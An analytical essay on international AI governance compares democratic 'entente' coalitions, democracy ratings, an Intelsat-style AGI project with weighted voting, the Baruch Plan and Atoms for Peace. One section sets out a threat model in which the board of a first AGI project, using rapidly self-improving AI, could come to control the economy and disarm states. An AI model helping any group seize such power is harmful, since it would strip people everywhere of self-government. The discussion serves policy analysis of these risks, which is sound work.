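Equal access to powerful AI would be hard to arrange and even harder to maintain. Supporters of a democracies-first policy accept that some states will be ahead and want those states to be democracies. The democracies would later offer everyone else a share, subject to conditions.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei called this an "entente strategy." A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking machines away from its adversaries. It would use its lead to gain military superiority and offer the benefits of AI to any country that supported its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries joined, the holdouts would eventually do better to give up competing than to resist a stronger opponent.

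Fifteen months later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei gave another reason for seeking a lead. Denying chips to autocracies might slow them by a few years, and democracies could use that time to build AI more carefully. In the most detailed version of the proposal, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), coalition members would share chips freely, coordinate safety rules, defend one another and reject AI-powered repression. Like-minded democracies would join first, and other countries could follow once they met the standards.

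In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wants the United States to have a lead of about two years. He expects superintelligence to give its owner an advantage like the one the American-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991, when it destroyed more than 3,000 tanks and lost 31. Once it was clear that the United States would win, he would have it offer China a deal. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a guarantee that nobody would interfere in its affairs.

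*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) puts less weight on winning the AI race and proposes a coalition of states. Members would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits, especially with poorer countries, and work together to keep non-members from acquiring dangerous systems. The United States and its allies could enforce these commitments because they account for more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain. A member that broke the rules would risk losing access to chips and models. O'Keefe leaves open whether only democracies could join.

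The argument that democracies should get powerful AI first depends on three claims: that democracies can get a useful lead and keep it, that they would use it with more restraint than other states, and that the states left behind would rather accept the offer than resist. O'Keefe's plan depends least on the second claim, because it would bind members to rules whatever their form of government.

### How long is the lead?

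Dan Wang estimates the American lead at six to nine months, about a third of the lead Aschenbrenner wanted, and in December 2026 the best Chinese open-weight model was only three months behind the best public closed models. Aschenbrenner gives the example of a six-month delay at a critical point to make a system safe. If Wang is right, that delay would use up at least two-thirds of the lead, and possibly all of it. If AI sped up research, the same lead would give a larger military advantage, but developers would have no more time to check their work.

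Chips are a better basis for a longer lead, since the United States has seven to nine times as much AI computing power as China. Amodei thinks China is several years behind in mass-producing frontier chips, but doubts that export controls could delay it for more than a few years before it makes its own. The plan therefore works only if the decisive stage of AI development comes soon. It also depends on the US government keeping the controls tight, and the current administration has agreed to H200 chip sales to China.

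Theft could end the lead sooner. Aschenbrenner warned that Chinese spies could take key training methods or model weights from poorly guarded American laboratories. Anthropic asks for protection against distillation as well as stricter chip controls. Even with perfect security, rival American companies would have to agree to slow down together, or one of them would use the lead time to get ahead of the others. Amodei proposes a common legal framework for companies in democracies, but none existed at the end of 2026.

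### Do democracies use power with more restraint?

Members of a democratic coalition could probably count on restraint from one another, but China and Russia would have less reason to expect it. Established democracies have almost never fought each other, but Michael Doyle, who revived interest in this pattern in 1983, noted that they are quite willing to fight non-democracies. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that turned out not to exist, and it helped overthrow elected governments in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954. Alexander Downes found that democracies at war had targeted enemy civilians at least as often as other states, mostly when a war became long and bloody. However, the United States did not use its monopoly on the atomic bomb to conquer anyone.

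Democracies also abuse surveillance at home, but their courts and legislatures sometimes stop it. The US National Security Agency had secretly collected records of most Americans' phone calls for years when Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed the program in 2013. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that it was illegal, and Congress ended the bulk collection a month later. China has no court or legislature that could restrain its security services in this way. But the US reform depended on a leak, and it protected Americans much more than foreigners, whose communications abroad the agency can still collect without individual warrants.

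Aschenbrenner's argument for democracy relies on this ability to correct mistakes, not on a claim that democracies have better values. The weakening of checks on American presidents is therefore a problem for the argument. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) found that its measure of Congress's power to constrain the president fell by a third during 2025, to its lowest level in over a century. Elections remained about as fair as before, so voters could still remove the government.

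The democracies are still better than China, by a wide margin for the people they govern and a narrower one for foreigners. That advantage may not last once a government has decisive AI. A court order stops a surveillance program because officials obey it, and AI could leave very few officials whose obedience matters.

### Would the excluded states take the offer?

Most countries, such as Vietnam and Kenya, cannot build frontier AI, so they would give up little by accepting rules about it in exchange for chips and models. China would give up much more, because it would have to abandon a program that is only months behind the frontier and trust a rival to treat it well afterward.

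Aschenbrenner would make the offer once China knows it has lost, but China has to decide whether to resist before then. In the earlier bargaining example, war today was worth 1.8 to the laggard. Even if the leader conceded everything at stake today, worth 1, the laggard would still need to be able to count on another 0.8 of the 3 at stake later. By then, its own strength would secure only 0.1. It would have to trust the leader for the other 0.7, unless some mechanism made the leader's promise credible.

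Aschenbrenner recognizes part of this danger in *Situational Awareness*, which predicts that incentives to strike first will initially be "tremendous." His proposed deal is partly meant to prevent a last attempt at sabotage. Mark Brakel's *Panda vs. Eagle* (2024) goes further, predicting that China and Russia would probably take military action to stop the United States from becoming a permanent hegemon. "Probably" seems too strong for open war between nuclear powers, but reasonable for cyberattacks on a data center.

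The coalition's aims could make the offer harder to accept. Aschenbrenner promises noninterference, but Amodei wants democracies to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside." He also considers the view that autocracy may become unacceptable once AI is powerful enough. Chinese leaders may take this as a plan to remove them. Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991" would not reassure them either, since Xi Jinping reportedly told officials in 2012 that the Soviet Communist Party fell because nobody in it was man enough to resist.

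The June 2026 version is easier to accept because Amodei says each nation would keep full authority over its own affairs. But members would have to reject AI-powered repression, which the Chinese government already practices. A ruling party could agree to stop only if it believed it could stay in power without such tools.

The claims about the lead and the offer also conflict, because a small, temporary lead gives China little reason to give up its program, while a large, lasting one gives it more reason to attack before the lead is complete. Supporters can answer that a close race is dangerous too, because both sides would skip safety work and each new weapon could upset deterrence. That is a good reason to avoid a close race, but an agreement to slow down would also avoid one. Aschenbrenner calls such a treaty "fanciful" because a state that broke it could gain a decisive advantage within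 months.

These arguments assume that the winner could control the AI it builds. Brakel points out that Aschenbrenner himself says that controlling AI much smarter than people is an unsolved problem. If nobody solves it in time, a democracy would be no better off winning the race than an autocracy would.

### Which countries are democracies?

The two best-known sets of ratings come from Freedom House, in Washington, and V-Dem, a research project in Gothenburg, Sweden. Freedom House's analysts answer 25 questions about each country, worth up to four points each. Ten questions cover political rights and fifteen cover civil liberties. Freedom House uses the two totals to classify the country as "free," "partly free" or "not free."

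V-Dem uses a statistical model to combine the answers of more than 4,200 experts and estimate the uncertainty. Its electoral index measures whether elections are free and fair and whether people can speak and organize. Its liberal index adds the rule of law and checks on the executive. Both indices run from 0 to 1. Nord and colleagues then sort countries into liberal democracies, electoral democracies, electoral autocracies (which hold elections that fall short of democratic standards) and closed autocracies.

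The 2025 ratings differ most on the United States. Its V-Dem liberal score fell by about a quarter, from 0.75 to 0.57, and V-Dem reclassified it as an electoral democracy after more than 50 years as a liberal one. In Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026*, its score fell only three points, from 84 to 81, and it remained "free." That score put it level with South Africa and below South Korea and Panama, according to The Standard's *US earns its lowest ever score on freedom index*.

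V-Dem classifies India, Hungary and Turkey as electoral autocracies and Saudi Arabia as a closed autocracy, and finds the Gulf monarchies among the most autocratic countries in the world. Only Bolivia, Fiji and Malawi changed status in Freedom House's latest edition (Democracy Without Borders, 2026), so India and Hungary remained "partly free" and Turkey and the six Gulf monarchies "not free." In the previous edition, Hungary scored 65, India 63, Turkey 33 and Saudi Arabia 9. None of these ratings reflects events in 2026, such as Hungary's April election.

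The table shows who could join a coalition under several possible rules. NATO membership is included for comparison.

| Membership rule | Countries that qualify | United States | India | Hungary | Turkey | Gulf monarchies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem liberal democracies | 31 | No | No | No | No | No |
| All V-Dem democracies | 87 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Freedom House "free" | 88 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
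| Freedom House "free" or "partly free" | Up to 140 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| NATO members | 32 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The strictest rule would exclude the country with most of the computing power. A rule loose enough to admit India would also admit many governments that jail journalists or rig the terms of elections. Freedom House also keeps a list of electoral democracies, with 106 countries for 2025, so its data alone could be used to define at least three coalitions.

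The ratings are also uncertain near the cut-offs. Nord and colleagues count 87 democracies but say the number could be anywhere from 74 to 95. In a commentary printed in the same report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators call the boundaries between categories arbitrary and some of the report's conclusions overstated. They point out that liberal democracy scores did not change significantly in 175 of 179 countries in 2025. They agree, though, that the United States had the largest one-year fall in its history.

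This uncertainty matters little when scholars count democracies, but a government would object to losing access to AI chips over a hundredth of a point. When India was downgraded to "partly free" in 2021, its government called the downgrade "misleading, incorrect and misplaced," even though only its reputation was at stake.

A coalition could judge governments by how they use AI instead of how they choose their leaders. Amodei would require members to have safeguards like those the June essay proposes for the United States, including a ban on using fully autonomous weapons at home and an end to bulk government purchases of Americans' personal data for surveillance. This test bears more directly on repression than an overall democracy score does, and a country could meet it by changing a few laws. But the United States would have to change its own laws first, because it doesn't yet have these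 safeguards.

### When a member stops being a democracy

Hungary was a democracy when it joined the European Union in 2004. The European Parliament began proceedings against it in 2018 for endangering the EU's values, but suspending a member's vote requires the agreement of every other government, and for years Poland's government promised to block a suspension. Withholding money was easier, and the EU froze billions of euros meant for Hungary. It released about 10 billion of them in December 2023, the day before a summit where it needed Hungary's cooperation on Ukraine. The European Commission said the release was justified by Hungarian court reforms, but many members of the European Parliament suspected it was made in exchange for Hungary's cooperation.

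An AI coalition could cut off a member's chip supply or hosted access to models faster than the EU can suspend a member's voting rights. But like the EU, it would be tempted to overlook democratic backsliding by a member it needed, and it could not take back model weights it had already shared. Members whose commitment to democracy is in doubt could start with access that the other members can withdraw.

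Permanent expulsion would often be a mistake. Nord and colleagues report that about 70 percent of recent episodes of democratic decline ended in a reversal, often around the end of the first electoral cycle. Suspension with a clear route back would let an opposition party promise voters readmission, though it might also let the government blame foreigners for the country's troubles.

Nobody has a good plan for backsliding by the United States, whose Freedom House score has fallen 12 points since 2005, more than that of any other "free" country except Nauru and Bulgaria. The other members would depend on its models and most of its data centers, so they could hardly expel it. They have some influence, because a Dutch company makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips and a Taiwanese company makes the chips, but using that influence would mean threatening the country that protects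 Taiwan and most of Europe. O'Keefe suggests formal procedures to restrain powerful members from acting unilaterally, which would be easiest to agree on before anyone needs them.

### Democracies or allies?

Democracies and American allies are different groups, though American writers often treat them as the same. The Hoover Institution's *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (2024), for example, urges the United States to work with allies to secure "democratic advantage" in frontier AI. Turkey is an ally, but Freedom House rates it "not free." South Africa has the same Freedom House score as the United States, but it held naval exercises with Russia and China in 2023. An American official would probably trust Turkey with a sensitive model before South Africa. The tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule did not exactly match either the democracies or the allies.

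A club of allies has practical advantages. Its members already share secrets, have rules for protecting them, and would have to fight together if deterrence failed. But it would do little for people under repressive governments, because allies judge a state by how it will treat them rather than its own dissidents. It may also look more threatening to China than a group based on a standard of conduct, since China could in principle meet the standard but could never join an alliance directed against it.

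Gulf investment in AI companies further complicates the choice. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* describes state funds in Qatar and the UAE investing heavily in these companies, and Qatar's fund joined Anthropic's September 2025 funding round. Owning shares does not give a fund the model weights, but a company that depends on Gulf money has a reason not to press for rules that exclude Gulf states. Aschenbrenner opposes building large computing clusters in dictatorships that offer easy money. Amodei sees some case for data centers there if companies from democracies control them, but advises caution about very large ones.

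### States courted by both sides

Many governments do not want to choose between the United States and China, and some are valuable enough to avoid doing so. Ha-Chi Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, calls South Korea, Singapore and India "technological swing states" and describes three ways they use their position. They can delay commitments so that they keep access to both sides' technology. They can align with one side on only some matters, as India does by belonging to both the Quad (with the United States, Japan and Australia) and BRICS (which includes China and Russia). They can also act as go-betweens, translating between rival sets of rules and certifying that AI systems meet them.

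Chinese open-weight models give countries more bargaining power with a democratic coalition, because they can download the models without joining any coalition. Chips are the democratic coalition's more valuable offer, because countries can't download them. South Korea needs even that offer less than most countries do, because its companies make much of the memory that AI chips require.

These states can therefore bargain over the terms of admission. A coalition that wants India's engineers and market may decide that India is democratic enough. Singapore, which Freedom House rates "partly free," could then expect similar treatment. Each exception makes it harder to refuse the next applicant. If the coalition makes no exceptions, it risks driving useful partners toward China. The UAE has already obtained American chips without promising anything about how it treats its citizens.

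Swing states could also offer a neutrality that the coalition lacks. Tran argues that when great powers cannot verify each other's claims about AI, they may accept the word of a technically competent third country. China would be more likely to admit inspectors from Singapore than from a coalition formed to outcompete it.

### Is democracy a cover for American primacy?

Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, writes that some people privately call the strategy "hegemony" or "crush China," and argues that it would harm American security regardless of its ethics. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* makes a milder version of the point. The United States is the only democracy with companies at the frontier, so a democratic lead is for now an American one. In June 2026 the US government cut off Britain, Canada and France along with everyone else, which gives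 the critics some support. The Decoder also reports that critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition.

The argument may be sound even if it serves the interests of those who make it. Someone who expects one country to lead regardless can reasonably prefer a country whose press can expose abuses and whose voters can change the government. Anthropic has also asked for binding tests that could block its own models. The United States could better answer the charge of hegemony by accepting obligations to its partners, such as a rule against cutting them off without consulting them. Amodei's proposed coalition would commit its members to sharing chips, but the June 2026 essay does not mention guaranteed access to models.

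Jordan Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, objects that a closed group cannot manage dangers that cross borders. It could not inspect the countries it excludes, and those countries would have had no part in writing the rules. By V-Dem's count, a coalition of all democracies would represent 26 percent of the world's people, and one of liberal democracies only 7 percent. Ryan wants the United Nations to begin work on verification and to give the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks a central part in setting standards.

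Ryan acknowledges that broad agreements can fail even after years of negotiation, as when the United States walked away from talks on biological weapons inspections in 2001. A coalition with fewer members could start sooner, and O'Keefe would have poorer countries help design its benefits from the beginning. O'Keefe also expects that the coalition might have to admit China if China learns to make its own advanced chips, because the coalition could no longer enforce its rules by withholding chips. China would have a stronger bargaining position by then, so the coalition might get better terms by negotiating while China still needs its chips.

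## Could a single custodian hold powerful AI for everyone?

A single custodian would be the only body allowed to build frontier AI, whereas a coalition of democracies could agree on common rules and still have several members building it. The United States proposed something similar to a single custodian for nuclear energy in 1946, when no other country had the atomic bomb.

### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946, a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal asked a group of consultants, led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, how the world could control nuclear energy. They rejected a system of national programs checked by inspectors. A large reactor can produce both electricity and bomb material, so inspectors would have had to work out what its owner intended.

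*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, and would own the refineries, the stockpiles and the plants that could make bomb material. Anyone else's uranium mine would then be illegal, whatever its purpose. In a passage reproduced by Atomic Archive, the report argued that an operation that should not exist is far easier to spot than the misuse of a lawful one. The Authority would spread its plants among countries so that none would have a large advantage if the arrangement collapsed.

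Countries could still run research reactors and, later, power plants under license. The Authority would lease them "denatured" fuel, which the consultants believed was unsuitable for bombs. They were wrong, so their distinction between safe and dangerous activities would have failed.

Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman chose as negotiator, presented a tougher version to the United Nations on June 14, 1946. The consultants had left out penalties to avoid suggesting that they mistrusted the Soviet Union, according to OSTI's *international control*, a US government history. Baruch wanted punishment for violators to be certain, with no great power able to veto it. In his speech, published in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he warned that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, which left little time for debate.

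The Baruch Plan's order of steps favored the United States. The Soviet Union would have to open its territory to a survey of raw materials at the start, but the United States would give up its bombs only once the control system was working. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this a "hidden U.S. veto," because the Americans could have walked away partway through and lost little. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed nearly the reverse. Every country would destroy its atomic weapons within three months of the treaty taking effect, and each would punish its own violators. Only the United States had any weapons to destroy, so each government was asking the other to take the irreversible step first.

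At the end of December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from going further. The Carnegie Endowment attributes the refusal to Stalin's unwillingness to limit Soviet sovereignty and to the progress of the Soviet bomb. Stalin had begun a crash program in August 1945, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Gromyko concluded forty years later that Stalin would never have given up the bomb and did not expect Truman to do so either.

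The dispute over the veto in the Baruch Plan probably mattered less than it seemed to, since the only real way to punish a great power was war. Zaidi and Dafoe find that the plan had several problems, each enough to make it fail. By mid-1946, the Truman administration had lost hope and was negotiating mainly for propaganda. The plan's failure is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if two governments seriously wanted a shared monopoly. It does show how hard it is to create one when the country that is behind expects to catch up soon, as the Soviet Union did when it tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

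### Who could be the custodian?

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) revives the 1946 idea under the name "International Monopoly." One international body would control the supply of advanced chips, as the Authority would have controlled uranium. States would have to account for their chips, but inspectors would not need to examine every training run. If the custodian got far enough ahead, others might stop trying to compete, and the monopoly would then need little policing.

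AI chips are harder to monopolize than uranium was in 1946, because companies of all kinds depend on them and hardly any business depended on uranium. Better algorithms also keep reducing the computing power needed for a given level of ability, so the custodian would have to track smaller and smaller collections of chips. Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case of major powers agreeing to restrict a powerful military technology that had no substitute. They think it is too early to say whether a monopoly is more feasible than inspections or a ban on spreading the technology.

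The custodian could be one state, a coalition or a body open to every country. One state could start soonest. The US government, for example, would not need a treaty to bring American laboratories together, and most of the world's AI computing power is already in the country. But even American officials might have little say in such a project. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, recalls that Truman was not told of the wartime atomic bomb project while he was vice president and learned of it only after President Roosevelt died.

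A global body would give every government, including China's, some claim on the project. It would need the agreement of governments that distrust one another, and it could become as deadlocked as the Security Council. Spying would also be very hard to prevent with staff from nearly 200 countries.

The philosopher Bostrom would rather let companies build powerful AI and let the whole world buy shares in them. There could be one such company or several. The host government would regulate them but promise not to nationalize them or force foreigners to sell. Other governments could buy large stakes, perhaps up to 20 percent each. Rival governments could invest too, and a rival that owned part of the leading company would lose money by sabotaging it.

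To compare this model with an American state project, Bostrom uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). If Americans owned the project equally and nobody else owned any of it, the worldwide figure would be about 0.96. Global stock ownership is slightly less unequal, at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. But control could be much more concentrated than profits. Bostrom's example includes founders' shares with 1,000 votes each. If these made up 1 percent of the company's shares and the rest had one vote each, the founders would have 91 percent of the votes.

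Owning shares also doesn't guarantee access to the AI. The US order of June 2026 cut off Qatar too, although its state fund had invested in Anthropic. Bostrom accepts that a host government might restrict exports and that share ownership alone would not make rivals give up their own programs. Governments could encourage open investment without a treaty, and it might make a race less bitter, but it would not stop the race.

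### How the United States lost control of Intelsat

William MacAskill, another philosopher, prefers a coalition of governments modeled on Intelsat, the organization that built the first global network of communications satellites. He and Rose Hadshar recount Intelsat's history in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a study from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI.

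The United States could have built the network alone, but it invited other countries to join because it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War, and a system imposed by one country would have been a poor way to do that. In 1964 it signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Members invested money and received satellite service, a financial return and access to the technology.

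Votes depended on use, which the members first estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States started with 60.1 percent of the votes and could never fall below 50.5 percent. Important decisions also needed 12.5 percent from other members. For some of these decisions, the requirement dropped to 8.5 percent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5 percent, so the Europeans could delay those decisions but not block them.

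An American company, COMSAT, managed the Intelsat system. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. But the interim agreements required the members to negotiate permanent ones, and the Americans expected to be in a weaker position by then. From 1973, the permanent agreements capped the American vote at 40 percent, and COMSAT had lost its role as manager by 1979. National and regional satellites, and later fiber-optic cables, took much of Intelsat's business. Its members privatized it in 2001.

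Intelsat is good evidence that allies will join a project in which one country has most of the votes, if they get useful service and a promise of better terms later. It is much weaker evidence about rivals or weapons, because the Soviet Union set up its own network, Intersputnik, in 1971, and armed forces kept separate satellites for secret communications.

### Counting the votes in an Intelsat for AI

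MacAskill's plan appears in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The project would have nine founding countries. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence, and the other four, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, supply essential parts of the chip industry. Other countries could buy in later.

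Members would need the project's permission to train any model using more than 10^27 computing operations. The project would hire one or more companies to do the work and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than those companies would otherwise attempt. A non-member that trained no such models and attacked no members would be "in good standing" and would get limited hosted access, trade in AI products and a small share of the profits. Other non-members would lose all AI-related trade.

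Votes would be proportional to ownership of the project. The United States would have 52 percent, the eight other founders 15 percent between them, and countries in good standing 10 percent. Later buyers could get the remaining 23 percent. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The United States could block any major decision, because the other shareholders together would have only 48 percent.

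A major decision would need 66.7 percent of the vote, almost 15 percentage points more than the United States would have. The United States and the eight other founders would together have 67 percent, just enough to pass a decision even if the remaining shareholders, with 33 percent, all opposed it. But if those shareholders were opposed, a single founder could defeat the decision by voting against it.

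Companies could own shares but not vote. If they bought the whole 23 percent, only 77 percent of the equity would carry votes, and the American share of the vote would rise to 52/77, or 67.5 percent. It is unclear whether countries in good standing could vote their 10 percent, since they would not be members. The table shows how much these details matter.

| Which shares carry votes | United States | Other founders | Countries in good standing | Later buyers | Extra votes Washington needs for two thirds |
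|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 52% | 15% | 10% | 23% | 14.7 points |
| All except those of countries in good standing | 57.8% | 16.7% | None | 25.6% | 8.9 points |
| All except the later buyers', because companies own them | 67.5% | 19.5% | 13% | None | None |
| Only the founders' | 77.6% | 22.4% | None | None | None |

If the United States held two thirds of the votes by itself, it would need only the agreement of five other founders to pass a decision. The main proposal includes that rule, but the draft treaty attached to it requires only two thirds of the votes. The United States could hold that share at the start, because the project would sell the 23 percent in stages. If unsold shares carried no votes, it would have at least two thirds until other governments had bought more than one percentage point. Writing the founders' rule into the treaty would prevent the United States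 from deciding alone.

Enforcement would also count as a major decision, so the United States could block penalties for its own violations. In 1946 Baruch refused to allow the Soviet Union this kind of veto. MacAskill would partly offset the US veto with physical checks, such as shared off-switches and split keys to the model weights.

America's partners might accept these terms because the alternative could be an American project in which they had no votes. MacAskill advises them to form a bloc before talks begin, as the Europeans did over Intelsat. The Dutch and Japanese could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment.

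### Time to slow down, and a bigger prize for thieves

A developer with no close competitor could pause for a few months to test a system whose abilities were growing quickly, and could put off the most dangerous military uses. Members would no longer race one another, which would remove one of the main weaknesses of a democratic lead spread over several rival companies.

Outsiders could still be racing. Bostrom doubts that any joint international project feasible today would be big enough to gain a commanding lead unless other countries also agreed to stop. China is only months behind, so a coalition that paused for six months might lose its lead. MacAskill wants the larger training runs partly to widen the gap, and accepts that they would bring AGI sooner. Chinese leaders could see these runs as a bid for domination and try to sabotage them.

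One project would be easier to guard than many. Even with a yearly risk of 20 percent, a single custodian would be less likely to leak the model than the twenty holders in the earlier illustration combined. But a theft would matter more, because the thief would become the only other holder of the model rather than the twenty-first.

Requiring broad agreement would slow the project down. The delay could be useful when members are deciding whether to deploy a new model, since nothing would happen until enough of them were satisfied. It would be dangerous if they needed the model quickly to defend against an attack. Further training is not on MacAskill's list of major decisions, so the United States could continue it alone, as long as it followed a safety policy that two thirds of the votes had approved.

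China could join as a later buyer if it gave up independent frontier training. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founders partly to make it easier for China to join. Even if China bought the entire 23 percent and every country in good standing voted with it, together they would have 33 percent of the votes, not quite enough to block a major decision. If China stayed outside but remained in good standing, and every other country qualified too, it would get about 0.9 percent of the equity.

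The Soviet Union rejected a plan under which the United States would eventually have given up its bombs. MacAskill's plan offers China less in this respect, because it would leave the AI mostly under American control. A joint US-Chinese laboratory would at least treat China as an equal. The threat to cut off AI-related trade might persuade a small country, but China has its own models and makes some of its own chips.

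### Could the project become a world government?

A successful monopoly could be more dangerous than a failed one. In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), MacAskill describes how the first AGI project might come to rule the world without anyone having decided that it should. The project's board would probably have the last word on the AI's basic instructions. If the AI then quickly improved to far beyond human level, the board would control the means to run most of the economy, stop competitors and disarm other states. National governments would regain power only if the board chose to return it.

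None of this would happen if progress were slow or competitors soon caught up. Fearon's point about submarines and hidden warheads is also a reason to doubt that the project could disarm a nuclear power. But a board might not need to disarm a country whose economy depended on the board's AI.

Making the project a coalition would reduce this danger in one respect, because each member would have a reason to stop the others from seizing control. A would-be dictator would have to win over or deceive several governments. But it would also increase the danger, because countries outside the coalition would have less influence than they would over a purely American project. The Netherlands and Japan could threaten to stop supplying the United States if it were acting alone, but as founders of the coalition they would be on its side.

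Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that an international custodian might be unable to dominate anyone because it would have no army, but they also warn that a state or group of states could capture it. MacAskill's design would put half of the data centers in the United States, which has an army. A custodian without an army could also still use frontier AI to carry out cyberattacks.

MacAskill would make the arrangement temporary, as Intelsat's was. Members would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. The United States kept its promise to renegotiate Intelsat, but its lead was shrinking at the time. If its lead in AI were growing, it would have less reason to give up votes, and its partners would have less power to make it do so.

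### Whose consent would it have?

Like almost every government, a custodian would lack the actual consent of the people under it. An American project would answer, at best, to voters who make up about 4 percent of the world's population. The nine founders together have about 760 million people, roughly 9 percent of the world's population. Under Bostrom's model, influence would depend on wealth, and the richest 1 percent of people own almost half of the world's wealth.

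A United Nations project would have the broadest support among governments, but not necessarily among people. Most people live in autocracies by V-Dem's count, so they could not vote out their representatives. If each country had one vote, New Zealand's five million people would have as much say as India's 1.4 billion.

MacAskill defends a narrow coalition partly by arguing that most of the gain comes from avoiding rule by one person. Replacing one ruler with a hundred million voters represents a hundred million times as many people, while going from several hundred million people to all eight billion represents only about ten times as many. This is a good reason to fear a dictator more than a coalition, but the comparison measures the range of views heard, not whether people have a say in the power over them. Under the coalition, about nine in ten people would have almost no say. MacAskill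 calls this unjust and defends it only as perhaps the best feasible option. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect poorer countries to hesitate before trusting rich ones with so much power.

A custodian could earn some legitimacy by protecting basic rights, which is Buchanan's main test for governments. It would be well placed to do so because a government cut off from a monopoly's best system could not find an equally good one, whereas Mali's security services could move to other models after Anthropic cut them off. Under MacAskill's conditions for good standing, the custodian would make little use of this leverage, because the conditions cover frontier training and attacks on members but not how a government treats its own citizens. If a founder used the AI against its own people, those people would have no equally strong system to turn to for help.

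## What happened when the United States shared nuclear technology under Atoms for Peace?

After the Baruch Plan failed, the United States tried to keep nuclear technology to itself. A 1946 law barred the government from sharing it even with Britain, which had helped build the wartime bomb. This did not delay other countries for long. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain in 1952, and by then Canada, France and Norway had working reactors. The United States then offered other countries nuclear technology for peaceful uses if they promised not to build weapons with it.

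### How the program worked

President Eisenhower announced the policy in *Atoms for Peace* (1953), a speech to the United Nations on December 8. He proposed that the nuclear powers give uranium and other bomb material to an international agency, which would distribute it for medicine, farming and electricity. Whatever they gave away could no longer go into bombs. The United States had the larger stockpile, so giving up material would weaken it less than it would weaken the Soviet Union.

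The agency never became much of a uranium bank, because the United States preferred to deal with each country directly. Congress rewrote the law in 1954 to allow such agreements, provided the recipient promised not to use American help for any military purpose. Turkey signed the first agreement in 1955, and about forty countries had one by the early 1960s. A typical agreement covered a small research reactor and up to six kilograms of the type of uranium that splits easily, diluted so that it could not readily be used in a bomb. The US government offered to pay half the reactor's cost, up to $350,000. It later relaxed the limit on fuel and exported weapons-grade uranium for some research reactors.

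Knowledge spread faster than equipment. Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, opened a school for foreign nuclear engineers in 1955. At a conference in Geneva that August, governments published much previously secret research, including a French account of how to extract plutonium from used reactor fuel.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in Vienna in 1957 to promote nuclear energy and to check that nobody diverted it to weapons. It had no standard inspection rules until 1961, and the first ones covered only small reactors. A country could also have one reactor under inspection and another with no inspections at all.

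The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, turned the offer into a general bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to let the IAEA inspect all their nuclear material. In return, the treaty recognized their right to peaceful nuclear energy, and the five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 promised to share civilian technology and negotiate toward disarmament. A 2015 forum from H-Diplo/ISSF, a scholarly network, questions whether this exchange was mainly generous. It describes newer research arguing that the United States and the Soviet Union had no noble purpose when they colluded to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

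### Which governments got help?

Many recipients were dictatorships. The United States made agreements with Spain under Francisco Franco, Portugal under António Salazar, Iran under the Shah, and the authoritarian governments of Taiwan, South Korea and South Vietnam. South Africa, where almost everyone allowed to vote was white, also got a research reactor.

Regime type still had some influence. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann, 2009) examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. It found that suppliers favored their allies and the enemies of their enemies, and that democratic suppliers also favored other democracies. Concern about spreading weapons explained very little of their choices.

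The United States gave its most sensitive permissions to a smaller group. According to Cole Harvey of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, until 2010 it had given advance consent to extract plutonium from American-supplied fuel only to Japan and the members of Euratom, the European atomic energy community. These were democracies, but nearly all were also American allies, so it is hard to tell whether democracy or alliance counted for more.

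### India's 1974 test

Canada agreed in 1955 to supply India with a 40-megawatt research reactor. In February 1956 the United States provided 21 tons of heavy water for the reactor, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Nuclear India and the Non-Proliferation Treaty*. The reactor was well suited to making weapons-grade plutonium. It also ran on natural uranium, which India could mine and prepare itself, so no foreign supplier could shut the reactor down by withholding fuel.

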